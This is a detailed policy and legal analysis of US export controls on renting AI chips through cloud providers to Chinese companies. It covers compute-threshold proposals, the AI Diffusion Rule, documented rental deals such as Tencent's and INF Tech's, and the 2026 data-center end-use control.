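Heim and Egan proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of any customer whose computing use passed 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The checks would cover the customer's owners and key staff, and providers would refuse computing above the threshold to organizations on the Entity List. Heim and Egan opposed banning whole countries at that stage because they thought existing models had not proved dangerous enough to justify it. They also thought that American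 companies would probably build the next generation first, and that the government could quickly shut off access if it turned out to be dangerous.

They also estimated what it would take to reach the threshold. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and they assumed that a developer would achieve 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $350 million at $5 per chip-hour. Finishing in 60 days would take at least 48,000 chips, and a provider would be very unlikely to overlook a customer renting that many.

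SIIA's *Comment of the Software & Information Industry Association to interim final rule* (2024) was much more pessimistic about what providers could find out. SIIA, a trade association with more than 400 member companies, wrote that providers generally don't know what models their customers are developing, because they have no access to customers' workloads and customers' content is encrypted. It added that customers treat their training methods and the volume and type of their data as commercial secrets. SIIA concluded that requiring providers to report on customers' models would produce little information and drive customers to foreign providers, and that BIS should ask the customers if it wanted the information.

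Heim and Egan's proposal avoids much of this objection because it does not require providers to look at code or data. A provider knows how many chip-hours it has billed and what kind of cluster the customer ordered, and it can observe patterns in network traffic. Large-scale training moves data constantly among thousands of chips but sends little outside the cluster, whereas serving a finished model to the public sends a steady stream of data to many addresses, and this traffic may fall at night. According to Heim and Egan, a customer who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider anyway.

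SIIA's objection is stronger when applied to the question BIS asked, which concerned models with "capabilities of concern". Traffic patterns may reveal a large training run, but they don't show whether the model is for translating novels or designing missiles. Billing records also don't show whether a customer used its chip-hours on one large model or ten smaller ones, so Heim and Egan described total use only as a first filter.

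Asking customers directly, as SIIA suggested, would fill in some of these details, but the customers with the most to hide would have the most reason to lie. Their answers could still be useful, because a provider could compare them with the customers' actual use, and the government might have grounds to penalize false statements.

The threshold was also very high compared with what Chinese companies were training. On Heim and Egan's assumptions, the Shanghai video company with 8,000 H100s would need about a year of continuous training to reach it. Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, one of China's leading models, used less than 4 percent of the threshold, so a scheme that checked only customers above the threshold would have missed it. Renting enough H100s to train Hunyuan-Large would have cost about $12 million at the same prices.

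Heim and Egan recommended that the Commerce Department collect figures every six months on how much computing American providers were supplying to each region. Providers would also share information about customers approaching the threshold, in case a customer was splitting its work among several of them. They could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the names that appear on two lists without revealing the others. The regional figures might have shown a rise in Chinese use, but not which companies were responsible or what they were training.

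Closing a customer's account also doesn't recover a model the customer has already trained and downloaded, so the provider has to act during training. Heim and Egan suggested warnings when a customer reached 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If a steady training run would reach the threshold in 60 days, the first warning would come on day 30, which leaves time to intervene if the government has already decided how to respond.

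### Competition from foreign providers

BSA argued that a country-wide ban would lead Chinese customers, and multinational companies doing business in China, to choose Chinese cloud providers. It said a ban could also speed up China's development of its own AI chips or encourage the theft of foreign technology. The National Foreign Trade Council similarly argued that foreign companies elsewhere would build their technology on Chinese clouds if they could not use American ones, according to Export Compliance Daily.

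SIIA was also concerned about Europe, where several governments were already trying to build up their own cloud companies. It feared that broad controls would make foreign customers more worried about depending on American technology. It asked BIS to apply any restrictions equally to American and foreign providers.

The best reply to these arguments is that foreign providers also need advanced chips, most of which were subject to the EAR. A provider in Singapore could not take over an American company's Chinese customers without enough of them. The US government could therefore require foreign providers to accept the same restrictions as a condition of buying chips, which would also meet SIIA's demand for equal treatment. Heim and Egan pointed out that the threat of withholding chips could bring some countries and companies into a common scheme, although they thought it would work best with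 willing partners.

This reply weakens as Chinese chips improve, and it does not help with chips that foreign providers already have. Heim and Egan shared some of the industry's concerns. They warned that if the United States acted alone, American cloud companies might transfer their overseas data centers to foreign owners outside the reach of US rules. But they expected American rules to have wide effects in the short term. They estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, and wrote that leading American technology companies owned most of them. Only a minority contained AI chips.

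BSA also wanted BIS to protect ordinary business software. Companies often use sales, personnel and design programs through the cloud, and many of these programs now include AI features. BSA argued that they don't give customers enough computing power to train a foundation model. This argument is convincing for a sales database, but less convincing as a reason to exempt every service sold as software or as a platform, since a provider could offer large-scale training under either name.

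### The January 2024 customer-identification proposal

The Commerce Department's next step came under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows the president to regulate many transactions involving foreigners after declaring a national emergency. SIIA had argued that Biden's executive order already seemed to cover BIS's question. The order required the department to propose rules for American cloud providers under the act by 28 January 2024. The declared emergency concerned malicious foreign cyber activity, not exports.

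The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 29 January 2024. It would have required American providers of infrastructure as a service to verify the identity of their foreign customers and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. In January 2021, President Trump had ordered the Commerce Department to develop identity checks because foreign hackers were using American servers to hide their attacks.

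Biden's order would also have required providers to report to the Commerce Department when a foreign person used their services to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Heim and Egan explained that the order initially set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and required the department to update it. They worried that a later definition might cover only models with hacking abilities, and urged the department to include other dangerous models explicitly.

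Under the EAR, BIS had to find either the movement of an item or a US person's support for a listed activity. The use of emergency powers avoided this requirement. A provider would have had to identify a foreign customer even if it sent that customer nothing and had no reason to suspect a weapons program.

The proposal would not have barred American providers from renting chips to Chinese companies. The Shanghai video company could have kept renting its 8,000 H100s after proving its identity. But the identity checks would have made the existing controls on US persons easier to enforce, because those controls depend on what a provider knows. A provider that had recorded a Chinese military-intelligence bureau as the owner of an account could not later claim that it did not know who the customer was.

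BSA asked the department to state more clearly that the rule did not cover software or platform services. It argued that American companies selling these services would otherwise be at a disadvantage because their European and Asian competitors had no similar duties. A platform service gives customers tools for building applications on machines that the provider manages. Exempting all platform services would have left a gap if any of them also let customers train very large models. An exemption based on how much computing a customer could use would have avoided this problem.

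The department had not adopted the proposal when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to require reports on AI training but left the 2021 order in place, so the department still had a basis for requiring identity checks.

### The cloud conditions in the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS took up the subject again under the EAR in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Industry had tried to prevent the rule. SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), a 20 December 2024 letter to the White House from technology companies' representatives, expressed "profound concern" about reports that the rule was coming.

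The rule's worldwide license requirement for AI chips had several exceptions. The most generous was for companies located and headquartered in the United States or 18 other places, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan. To use it, a seller had to obtain a signed certification from the company that would own the chips. Among other things, the owner had to agree to get BIS's permission before renting out the chips to train the most advanced AI models for any customer that was located or headquartered outside the 19 places, or had an ultimate parent outside them. The seller had to send the certification to BIS if the owner's chips reached a combined TPP of 253 million, roughly 16,000 H100s.

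BIS had found a way to regulate cloud services through the supply of chips. A German provider employing no US persons would have had to accept the condition to buy chips under the exception. The provider would then have needed permission to train such a model for a company from Poland or India, as well as for one from China, since none of these countries was among the 19.

The condition covered only models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, so the German provider could still have rented chips to a Chinese company to train a model the size of Hunyuan-Large. It could also have let the company use the chips to run a finished model. BIS excluded models whose weights were published and models trained with less computing than it would take to match the best published model. It is unclear how a provider should have treated a customer who promised to publish a model after training it.

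BIS described the condition in two ways. Its introduction to the rule referred to access "sufficient to train" one of these models, which suggests a limit on how much computing a customer could rent. The certification in the regulation referred to access "for training" such a model, which depends on what the customer does. A provider could follow the first version by counting chips and hours, but to follow the second it would need some of the information about customers' work that SIIA said providers did not have.

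An exception for small orders also allowed a company to receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million each year, or about 1,700 H100s, if neither it nor its parent was in a D:5 country or Macau. The certification for these orders contained no specific promise about cloud customers. The concession made sense if BIS was concerned only about the largest models, because 1,700 H100s would take more than four years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

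If they wanted large clusters, operators outside the 19 places could apply to become "national validated end users", which BIS approves in advance to receive chips. A Malaysian data center, for example, would normally have had to list its current and potential customers in its application. After approval, it would have had to send BIS a list of current customers twice a year. BIS would then have known much more about who was renting the chips.

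For data centers in the United States, BIS added a red flag about exporting the finished model. The rule required a license to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. If an American provider helped train such a model for a company headquartered outside the 19 places, there was a substantial risk that the customer would send the weights abroad without a license. BIS told providers to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, that they should apply for any required license or tell the customer to do so.

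In its earlier letters, BIS had told providers that they were not the exporters of their customers' data. BIS now warned that a provider might be aiding and abetting a customer's violation, which changed the emphasis without contradicting those letters. A provider in arrangement C would have had to pay attention to what its customer planned to do with the results. BIS added no new restrictions on using advanced models through applications or programming interfaces, where the customer never receives the weights.

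On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. The cloud conditions therefore never took practical effect. A seller shipping chips to a German provider had no reason to collect the certification, because BIS was not enforcing the license requirement that made the exception necessary.

The voluntary attestation for cloud providers that BIS suggested the same day had no computing threshold. A provider training a model the size of Hunyuan-Large for Tencent could truthfully have signed the certification in the AI Diffusion Rule, but not this attestation.

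## Real rental arrangements tested against the controls

While BIS considered restrictions on cloud access, Chinese universities and companies were renting chips they could not import. Reporters traced some of these rentals through public tenders and people involved in the deals. Most of the chips whose location is known were in third countries. In one case, US officials suspect a data center company sent its chips on to China.

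### Universities and Amazon's cloud

In August 2024 Reuters reported on more than 50 Chinese tender documents from the previous year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*, at least 11 Chinese organizations had sought restricted US technology through cloud services. Four named Amazon Web Services (AWS) as the provider, though they went through Chinese intermediaries.

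Shenzhen University bought an AWS account through a company called Yunda Technology, paying about $28,000 for access to A100s and H100s. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed, this would pay for eight H100s for about a month. Zhejiang Lab, which was developing a language model called GeoGPT, considered a slightly smaller purchase because Alibaba's cloud could not give it enough computing power, but did not go ahead.

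In March 2024 an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) sought a much larger rental, inviting bids to supply 500 cloud servers with eight A100s each, or 4,000 chips. A company called Hefei Advanced Computing Center Operation Management supplied them in April. Reuters could not establish which cloud provider was behind the deal, so the chips' owner and location are unknown.

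Sichuan University arranged to buy 40 million tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) from OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. The university was paying to use a finished model, so a control on renting chips might not have affected the purchase.

Tender documents are good evidence of what an organization asked for, and often of whom it paid, but they rarely show what it did with the chips. Shenzhen University, for example, did not specify its project. AWS said it complied with US law, and it removed some promotional posts from its Chinese-language platforms after Reuters asked about them.

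### INF Tech in Jakarta

The Wall Street Journal followed about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through two sales. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley, which then sold 32 racks containing the chips to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, for around $100 million. The user was INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care.

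According to Tom's Hardware, a Jakarta company operated the chips in that city, although PC Gamer wrote that they "made their way to China". INF Tech had only remote access. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal.

Two details made the deal look worse. Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. And according to Fudzilla, Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres found INF Tech as a customer.

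Fudzilla dates the sale to mid-2024, but Nvidia did not ship Blackwell chips until the very end of that year, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Indosat must therefore have received the chips after mid-2024, which slightly complicates the legal analysis.

### ByteDance and Tencent

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has rented chips both in the United States and abroad. TweakTown's *Loophole* describes a report by The Information that ByteDance rented Nvidia's best chips from the American company Oracle for use in the United States. According to the Financial Times, as summarized by Techzine, Chinese companies steadily moved more of their AI training abroad after the April 2025 restriction on H20s. ByteDance and Alibaba were among those using data centers in Southeast Asia.

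Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that the servers used H20s, but TechSpot reported that such clusters typically used chips from the H100 and A100 families. TechSpot's account is more plausible because a company renting abroad had little reason to choose a chip that Nvidia had weakened for China.

The size of ByteDance's rented capacity is uncertain. ChinaTalk says the biggest variable in its estimate of Chinese rentals is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving ByteDance and Oracle. It also groups the cluster with facilities "built by Chinese entities abroad", which leaves some doubt about who owns the chips.

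Tencent's deal with a Japanese cloud provider is better documented. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay the provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington research institute. That is $80,000 a chip. The Carnegie Endowment described such rentals as neither clandestine nor illicit under the law at the time.

### Megaspeed in Singapore

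Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centers in Malaysia, is accused of smuggling, with its rental business as a possible cover. The research group Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests the Malaysian data centers held tens of thousands fewer chips than Megaspeed had imported from Nvidia.

Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* gives a much larger figure. It reports allegations that Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, helped secure more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia imports and move 240,000 restricted chips into China. These figures are hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's. $7.5 billion divided by 240,000 is about $31,000 a chip, close to the price of an H100 bought as part of a server. So if all 240,000 chips came from those imports, almost nothing would have been left in Malaysia.

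The official record is more limited. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on 16 November that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. No one had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia by 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

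Later that month, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that diversion had occurred. Singapore's own investigation, which began in February 2025, concerns possible false declarations about server purchases, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (2026).

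Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes its statement that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of illicit transfers. Nvidia also said the claims had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked". BIS's inspection is better evidence than Nvidia's assurance, but the US government kept the criminal case open after that inspection.

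### Did an item move?

None of the rentals required sending chips to the customer. AWS kept the chips that Shenzhen University used, Indosat kept those INF Tech used, and the Japanese provider kept those Tencent used. BIS also apparently read the rules at the time to mean that taking on a new cloud customer was not an in-country transfer.

The chips first had to reach the foreign data centers, but exporting AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Japan needed no license under the 2023 rule if the buyer was not headquartered in China and had no Chinese parent. If Indosat received its racks after 15 May 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule required a license, but BIS was not enforcing the rule.

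If the allegations against Megaspeed are true, its case is different, because sending an H100 from Malaysia to China has required a license since 2022. Megaspeed's lawful cloud business would not exempt it from that requirement.

### Was there a supercomputer in China?

The supercomputer end-use control did not apply to the clusters in Indonesia, Malaysia, Japan and the United States. Among the rentals, it could have applied only to USTC's 4,000 A100s, which may have been in China.

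Even there, the chips probably fell short of the definition. Each ran at 19.5 teraflops at both ordinary 32-bit and 64-bit precision, for a combined 78 petaflops, below the thresholds of 200 petaflops at 32-bit and 100 at 64-bit. They would have qualified only if BIS counted their TF32 speed, which totaled 624 petaflops. The rental would still have needed no license. If the A100s had arrived before October 2022, their original delivery would also have been lawful.

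### Was the buyer headquartered in China?

ByteDance and Tencent would have needed a seller with a license to buy these chips, even in Malaysia or Japan. By renting, they stayed outside the license requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers. This depends on whether the cloud providers really own the chips, which is clearer for Tencent's deal than for the cluster in Johor.

The argument that the requirement covered chips bought "for" a Chinese tenant is strongest for INF Tech's deal, because Indosat seems to have bought the chips specifically to serve INF Tech. But Indosat paid for the racks and kept them, and it could presumably rent them to someone else if INF Tech left.

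Inspur's one-third stake in Aivres does not change the result. A stake of that size does not by itself make Inspur the ultimate parent of Aivres, and Nvidia's sale to Aivres was not an export because it took place inside the United States.

### Did a US person support a listed end use?

AWS, Oracle and Aivres are US companies, so the controls on what US persons may support applied to them. But nothing in the public record shows that they knowingly helped with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and training a financial model for INF Tech or a consumer app for ByteDance doesn't fall into either category.

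USTC is the closest case. In May 2024, a month after the institute got its servers, the US government added the university to the Entity List over quantum research with potential military and nuclear applications. The listing restricted shipments to USTC but did not prohibit renting computing power to it. However, a US provider that kept serving USTC would have had a new reason to ask whether its services might assist a nuclear weapons program. Nobody has shown that a US provider was involved.

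### Who knew what?

In the largest rentals, Aivres and Indosat knew that a company in Shanghai would use the racks, and Oracle almost certainly knew that ByteDance was a Chinese company. This knowledge did not create a license requirement, because renting to a civilian Chinese company was not a prohibited use. AWS may have known less about Shenzhen University, because Yunda Technology acted as an intermediary.

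A company that shipped servers to Megaspeed without a license would have broken the law if it had knowledge that they would go on to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but prosecutors would also want to know what Nvidia and the server makers had seen before then. Megaspeed itself would know if it had sent the chips to China.

| Case | Did the rental move an item? | Supercomputer in China? | Chinese-headquartered buyer? | US person supporting a listed end use? | Who knew of the Chinese user? | License needed for the rental? |
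|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | No | No evidence | No, AWS owned the chips | No evidence | Yunda; AWS unclear | No |
| USTC institute | No, if the supplier kept the servers | Only if they were in China and TF32 counts | Owner unknown | No evidence | The supplier | Probably not |
| INF Tech | No | No | No, on the usual reading | No evidence | Aivres and Indosat | Probably not |
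| ByteDance and Tencent | No | No | No, if the providers owned the chips | No evidence | The providers | No |
| Megaspeed | No, but it allegedly sent chips to China | Unknown | US officials call it Singaporean | No evidence | Under investigation | No, but any shipment to China needed one |

The November 2026 rule would change the result for INF Tech. The rule's threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s using the conversion in Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). The 2,300 Blackwell chips are far above that.

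### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

The individual cases account for only part of the rentals. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies could remotely use the equivalent of about 1.03 million H100s, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It calculated how many H100s other chips were equivalent to by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit numbers.

ChinaTalk used tenders and press reports to assign a range of possible sizes to each known cluster and to the data centers of American, European and other Asian providers. It added a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. It then used a computer to draw values from these ranges many times and took the middle result as its estimate. The multiplier is largely a guess, and ChinaTalk called this part of its work "the mother of all uncertainties".

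ChinaTalk compared the rentals with chips inside China:

| Source of computing power | Estimate, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |

Rentals therefore made up more than a third of the total of 2.8 million, and added about 56 percent to the computing power available inside China. Other counts can leave out capacity rented abroad, as Epoch AI's figures for China do.

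A second article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, based its estimate on what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement gives some support to the total but little to the rented share, since an overestimate of rentals could cancel out an underestimate of smuggling. The second article acknowledges that both totals may be wrong and match by coincidence.

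In May, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gave a much wider range, from 670,000 to about 9 million H100 equivalents. The lower figure comes from rentals that journalists and companies had reported. For the upper figure, King started with the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services left 16 million. Removing the capacity that leading American AI developers used left 11 million, and a closer look at the smaller buyers reduced this to 9 million.

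The 9 million is an estimate of everything available to rent worldwide, so Chinese companies could have used that much only by renting all of it. King thought the true figure was probably near 670,000 if the press reports were accurate. This is close to ChinaTalk's range, but the two estimates are not independent because both rely on published reports of the same kind of deals.

Only the providers could supply better figures. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would answer. King knew of no provider that gave the figure to the US government.

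It is also unclear how much of this capacity is useful for training large models. According to ChinaTalk, delays in sending data would probably prevent Chinese companies from using it for large-scale training. Delays would be a serious problem for a company training one model across many distant sites. They matter much less when all the chips are in one place, because the chips exchange most of the data among themselves and the engineers in China only need to send instructions and collect results. The reports about ByteDance and Alibaba suggest that companies do train models this way. A reader of the article suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

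### Is renting safer than selling?

Supporters of allowing rentals argue that rentals keep Chinese companies dependent on US technology. A company that rents Nvidia chips writes its software for them and gives less business to Chinese chipmakers. Heim and Egan pointed out that the provider can also monitor the customer's use and cut it off, which a seller of chips cannot do.

Events in November 2026 gave some support to both parts of this argument. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that before BIS issued its new rule, Nvidia was already limiting how much its overseas cloud partners could rent to Chinese customers, with a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese business. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that after the rule, some sellers told AI cloud companies they would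 supply no chips if any capacity went to Chinese firms. That condition is stricter than the rule, which has a threshold.

These sellers could pressure cloud companies because the companies wanted more chips, so the sellers had less power over a provider that already had all it needed. Warning of a cutoff can also increase rentals in the short term. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that Chinese companies hurried to rent Nvidia chips abroad when they expected tighter restrictions.

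By early December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chip suppliers. AIAIAI.FYI's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance move part of 2027 Nvidia budgets* (2026), summarizing a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says the shift included money for rented computing. Supporters of rentals had predicted such a shift, but it does not show that the companies would have stayed with Nvidia if rentals had remained open, since they may have wanted Chinese chips as a safeguard anyway.

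The main objection is that a customer can take a trained model home even though the chips stay abroad. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule's control on exporting model weights, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removed it.

A provider that reviewed its customers every six months could miss large training runs entirely. ChinaTalk puts the B200 at about 2.5 times the performance of an H100, which would make INF Tech's cluster equivalent to roughly 5,750 H100s. On Heim and Egan's assumptions, that cluster could complete a training run the size of Tencent's Hunyuan-Large in about 18 days. Tencent's 15,000 B200s could do it in under three days, and could reach the 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's order in about 11 weeks.

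Cutting off access would still stop the customer from training its next model on those chips. It would also affect a company that needed them to run its models for the public, because running models takes computing power every day. Renting therefore gives the US government more control than selling does, but only over what the customer does after the cutoff. The difference shrinks if nobody cuts off access. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years, which may cover most of a chip's useful life.

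Renting reduces the risk of smuggling only if the chips stay in the data center. A provider abroad can sell them to a buyer in China, who can then use them without monitoring. BIS agents visited Megaspeed in person, but more than a year later the US government was still investigating whether chips had gone to China.

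## License conditions and the 2026 end-use control on data centers

In most of the documented rentals, the controls stopped applying once the chips had lawfully reached the company that owned them. In 2026 BIS began making the supply of chips depend on whom the owner would later allow to use them. It did this in January through conditions on licenses for chips going to China, and in November through a new end-use control, section 744.24, on chips for data centers that serve companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries.

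### The January conditions on chips for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to export some AI chips from the United States to China or Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processing speed but faster memory, meets both limits, with a TPP of about 15,840 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's Blackwell chips exceed both limits.

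Some conditions are commercial. The applicant must certify, for instance, that the exports will not delay American orders and that an independent American laboratory will test each shipment. It must also show that, for a given chip, the computing power it sends to China is at most half of what it has shipped to American customers.

Other conditions cover remote users of the chips. The applicant must confirm that no military end user, military-intelligence end user or organization on the Entity List will get remote access. The applicant must also obtain a description of the Chinese recipient's customer checks and give it to BIS.

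This restriction goes well beyond the ordinary rules on rentals. Being on the Entity List did not stop USTC from renting computing power, but a Chinese cloud company that receives H200s under a January license may not give access to them to USTC or to the naval supply command from the earlier example, which section 744.6 did not cover. BIS had accepted in its 2009 letter on cloud computing that conditions on a computer's shipment could govern its later remote use, and it now applied that principle to AI chips.

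The applicant must also list any intended infrastructure-as-a-service users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba, North Korea or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those countries. For a Chinese cloud company, that is nearly every customer. A company planning to lease a whole cluster to three AI developers can easily name them, but a public cloud selling computing by the hour to thousands of accounts cannot know its customers in advance. BIS set no schedule for updating the list, although it had set one in the AI Diffusion Rule.

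If the recipient rents out the chips, the applicant must also verify two promises. The first is that the recipient or its customers will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the license, unless BIS agrees. The second is that they will not give a prohibited party remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. Read literally, the first promise would stop a Chinese developer that rents H200s from publishing its model's weights, as DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers regularly do, because anyone could then download them. The second would be hard to keep for any chatbot open to the public, because an army officer can sign up like anyone else.

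BIS wrote that it would routinely confirm the accuracy of these certifications. This is difficult because the applicant, usually an American seller, is vouching for the conduct of a company in China, and that company keeps the customer records. BIS can refuse the next license if it learns of a breach, which gives a cloud company that wants more chips a reason to comply. The conditions do not apply to H20s or older chips that reached China without such a license.

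The January rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered buyers outside the arms-embargoed countries, so Tencent had a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shenzhen than for one in Malaysia. However, a provider in Malaysia with no Chinese parent could buy the same chips freely and rent them to Tencent.

### Rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS released its next rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that the rule was 132 pages long and that the Commerce Department had used its powers under the 2018 export control act to skip the usual advance notice and comment. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

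This rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide license requirement, which BIS had never enforced. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS restored the earlier license requirements for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS said presented "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent can still receive chips in those five countries without that license, though Stan says the exemption depends on monthly reports.

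BIS kept the part of the AI Diffusion Rule that applies the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to every destination, so it can attach conditions to nearly all of Nvidia's data-center chips.

### How section 744.24 works

Suppose a Japanese cloud company orders 20 racks, each containing 72 Blackwell chips, from a Taiwanese server maker. The cloud company says it will rent ten racks to an AI developer in Shanghai and the other ten to Japanese customers.

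The server maker first has to check whether the racks are covered items. Morrison Foerster lists the covered items as the chips in entry 3A090 other than high-bandwidth memory, the computers and components in entry 4A090, related products in other entries, and associated software and technology. The racks are covered, but H20s would not seem to be, since they fall under entry 3A991. However, the government's 2025 notice to Nvidia separately restricts H20 sales to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad.

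The server maker needs a license if it knows at the time of the sale that the racks will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies from the restricted countries. Here it knows because the customer told it. If the customer had said nothing, the server maker would have to consider whether other signs made such a use highly probable. BIS also wrote that chip exporters and data centers must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers' ownership, a duty that providers did not previously have.

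"Significant" means more than 12 million in aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the TPP of all the chips. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips has a TPP of about 2.88 million, so ten racks have about 28.8 million. The Shanghai developer's access is well above the threshold.

Finally, the developer must have its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Group D:5 country, which it does. This test applies to the customer rather than the data center, although Johnson describes the covered data centers as being in arms-embargoed countries. A data center in Osaka or São Paulo is covered if it serves companies that meet it. The access may be direct or indirect, so a reseller between the Japanese company and the developer would make no difference.

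The server maker therefore needs a license, apparently for all 20 racks. Morrison Foerster describes the control as applying to items for use in a data center that provides the access, and the ten racks for Japanese customers are going to the same data center. Once a site passes the threshold, even a replacement server for a Japanese bank's workload could need a license. A provider can avoid this by serving its Chinese customers from a separate site.

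BIS still treats renting as less dangerous than buying. It reviews these applications case by case, whereas the Shanghai developer would face a presumption of denial if it tried to buy the racks for its own data center in Japan.

The license requirement also applies to other products that contain the chips. According to Morrison Foerster, companies that know of a prohibited data-center use cannot rely on the usual allowance for foreign-made goods with a small share of US content.

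### The threshold in chips and racks

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,840, according to its published specifications. Dividing 12 million by that figure gives 757.6, so 758 H100s are enough to pass the threshold. This table, calculated from Nvidia's specifications, shows that the number falls quickly with newer hardware.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP | Number needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
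| A100 chip | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,840 | 758 |
| GB200 rack (72 Blackwell chips) | 2.88 million | 5 |
| GB300 rack (72 Blackwell Ultra chips) | 4.32 million | 3 |
| Vera Rubin rack (72 Rubin chips) | 10.1 to 14.4 million | 1 or 2 |

Vera Rubin has a range because Nvidia advertises a higher 4-bit speed for inference than for training. A single rack stays under the threshold if the higher speed relies on a shortcut that the TPP formula excludes, and exceeds it otherwise.

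A cluster of 758 H100s is small by industry standards. It uses about one megawatt, a tenth of the size at which BIS recommended closer scrutiny of data centers in May 2025. But under Heim and Egan's efficiency assumptions, a customer with 757 H100s could complete a training run the size of Tencent's Hunyuan-Large in about four and a half months without passing the threshold.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A customer that rents 800 H100s for a weekend exceeds it, while one that rents 700 for five years does not. The AI Diffusion Rule's cloud condition was instead based on the total operations in a training run. BIS's new measure is much easier for providers to apply because they only have to count chips.

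Whether the new threshold is higher or lower than the supercomputer control's depends on which number format counts. Meeting the supercomputer threshold takes 2,986 H100s at ordinary 32-bit precision or 1,493 at 64-bit precision, so the new threshold is about a quarter of the first figure and half of the second. If TF32 speed counts, 405 H100s are enough, so the new threshold is higher.

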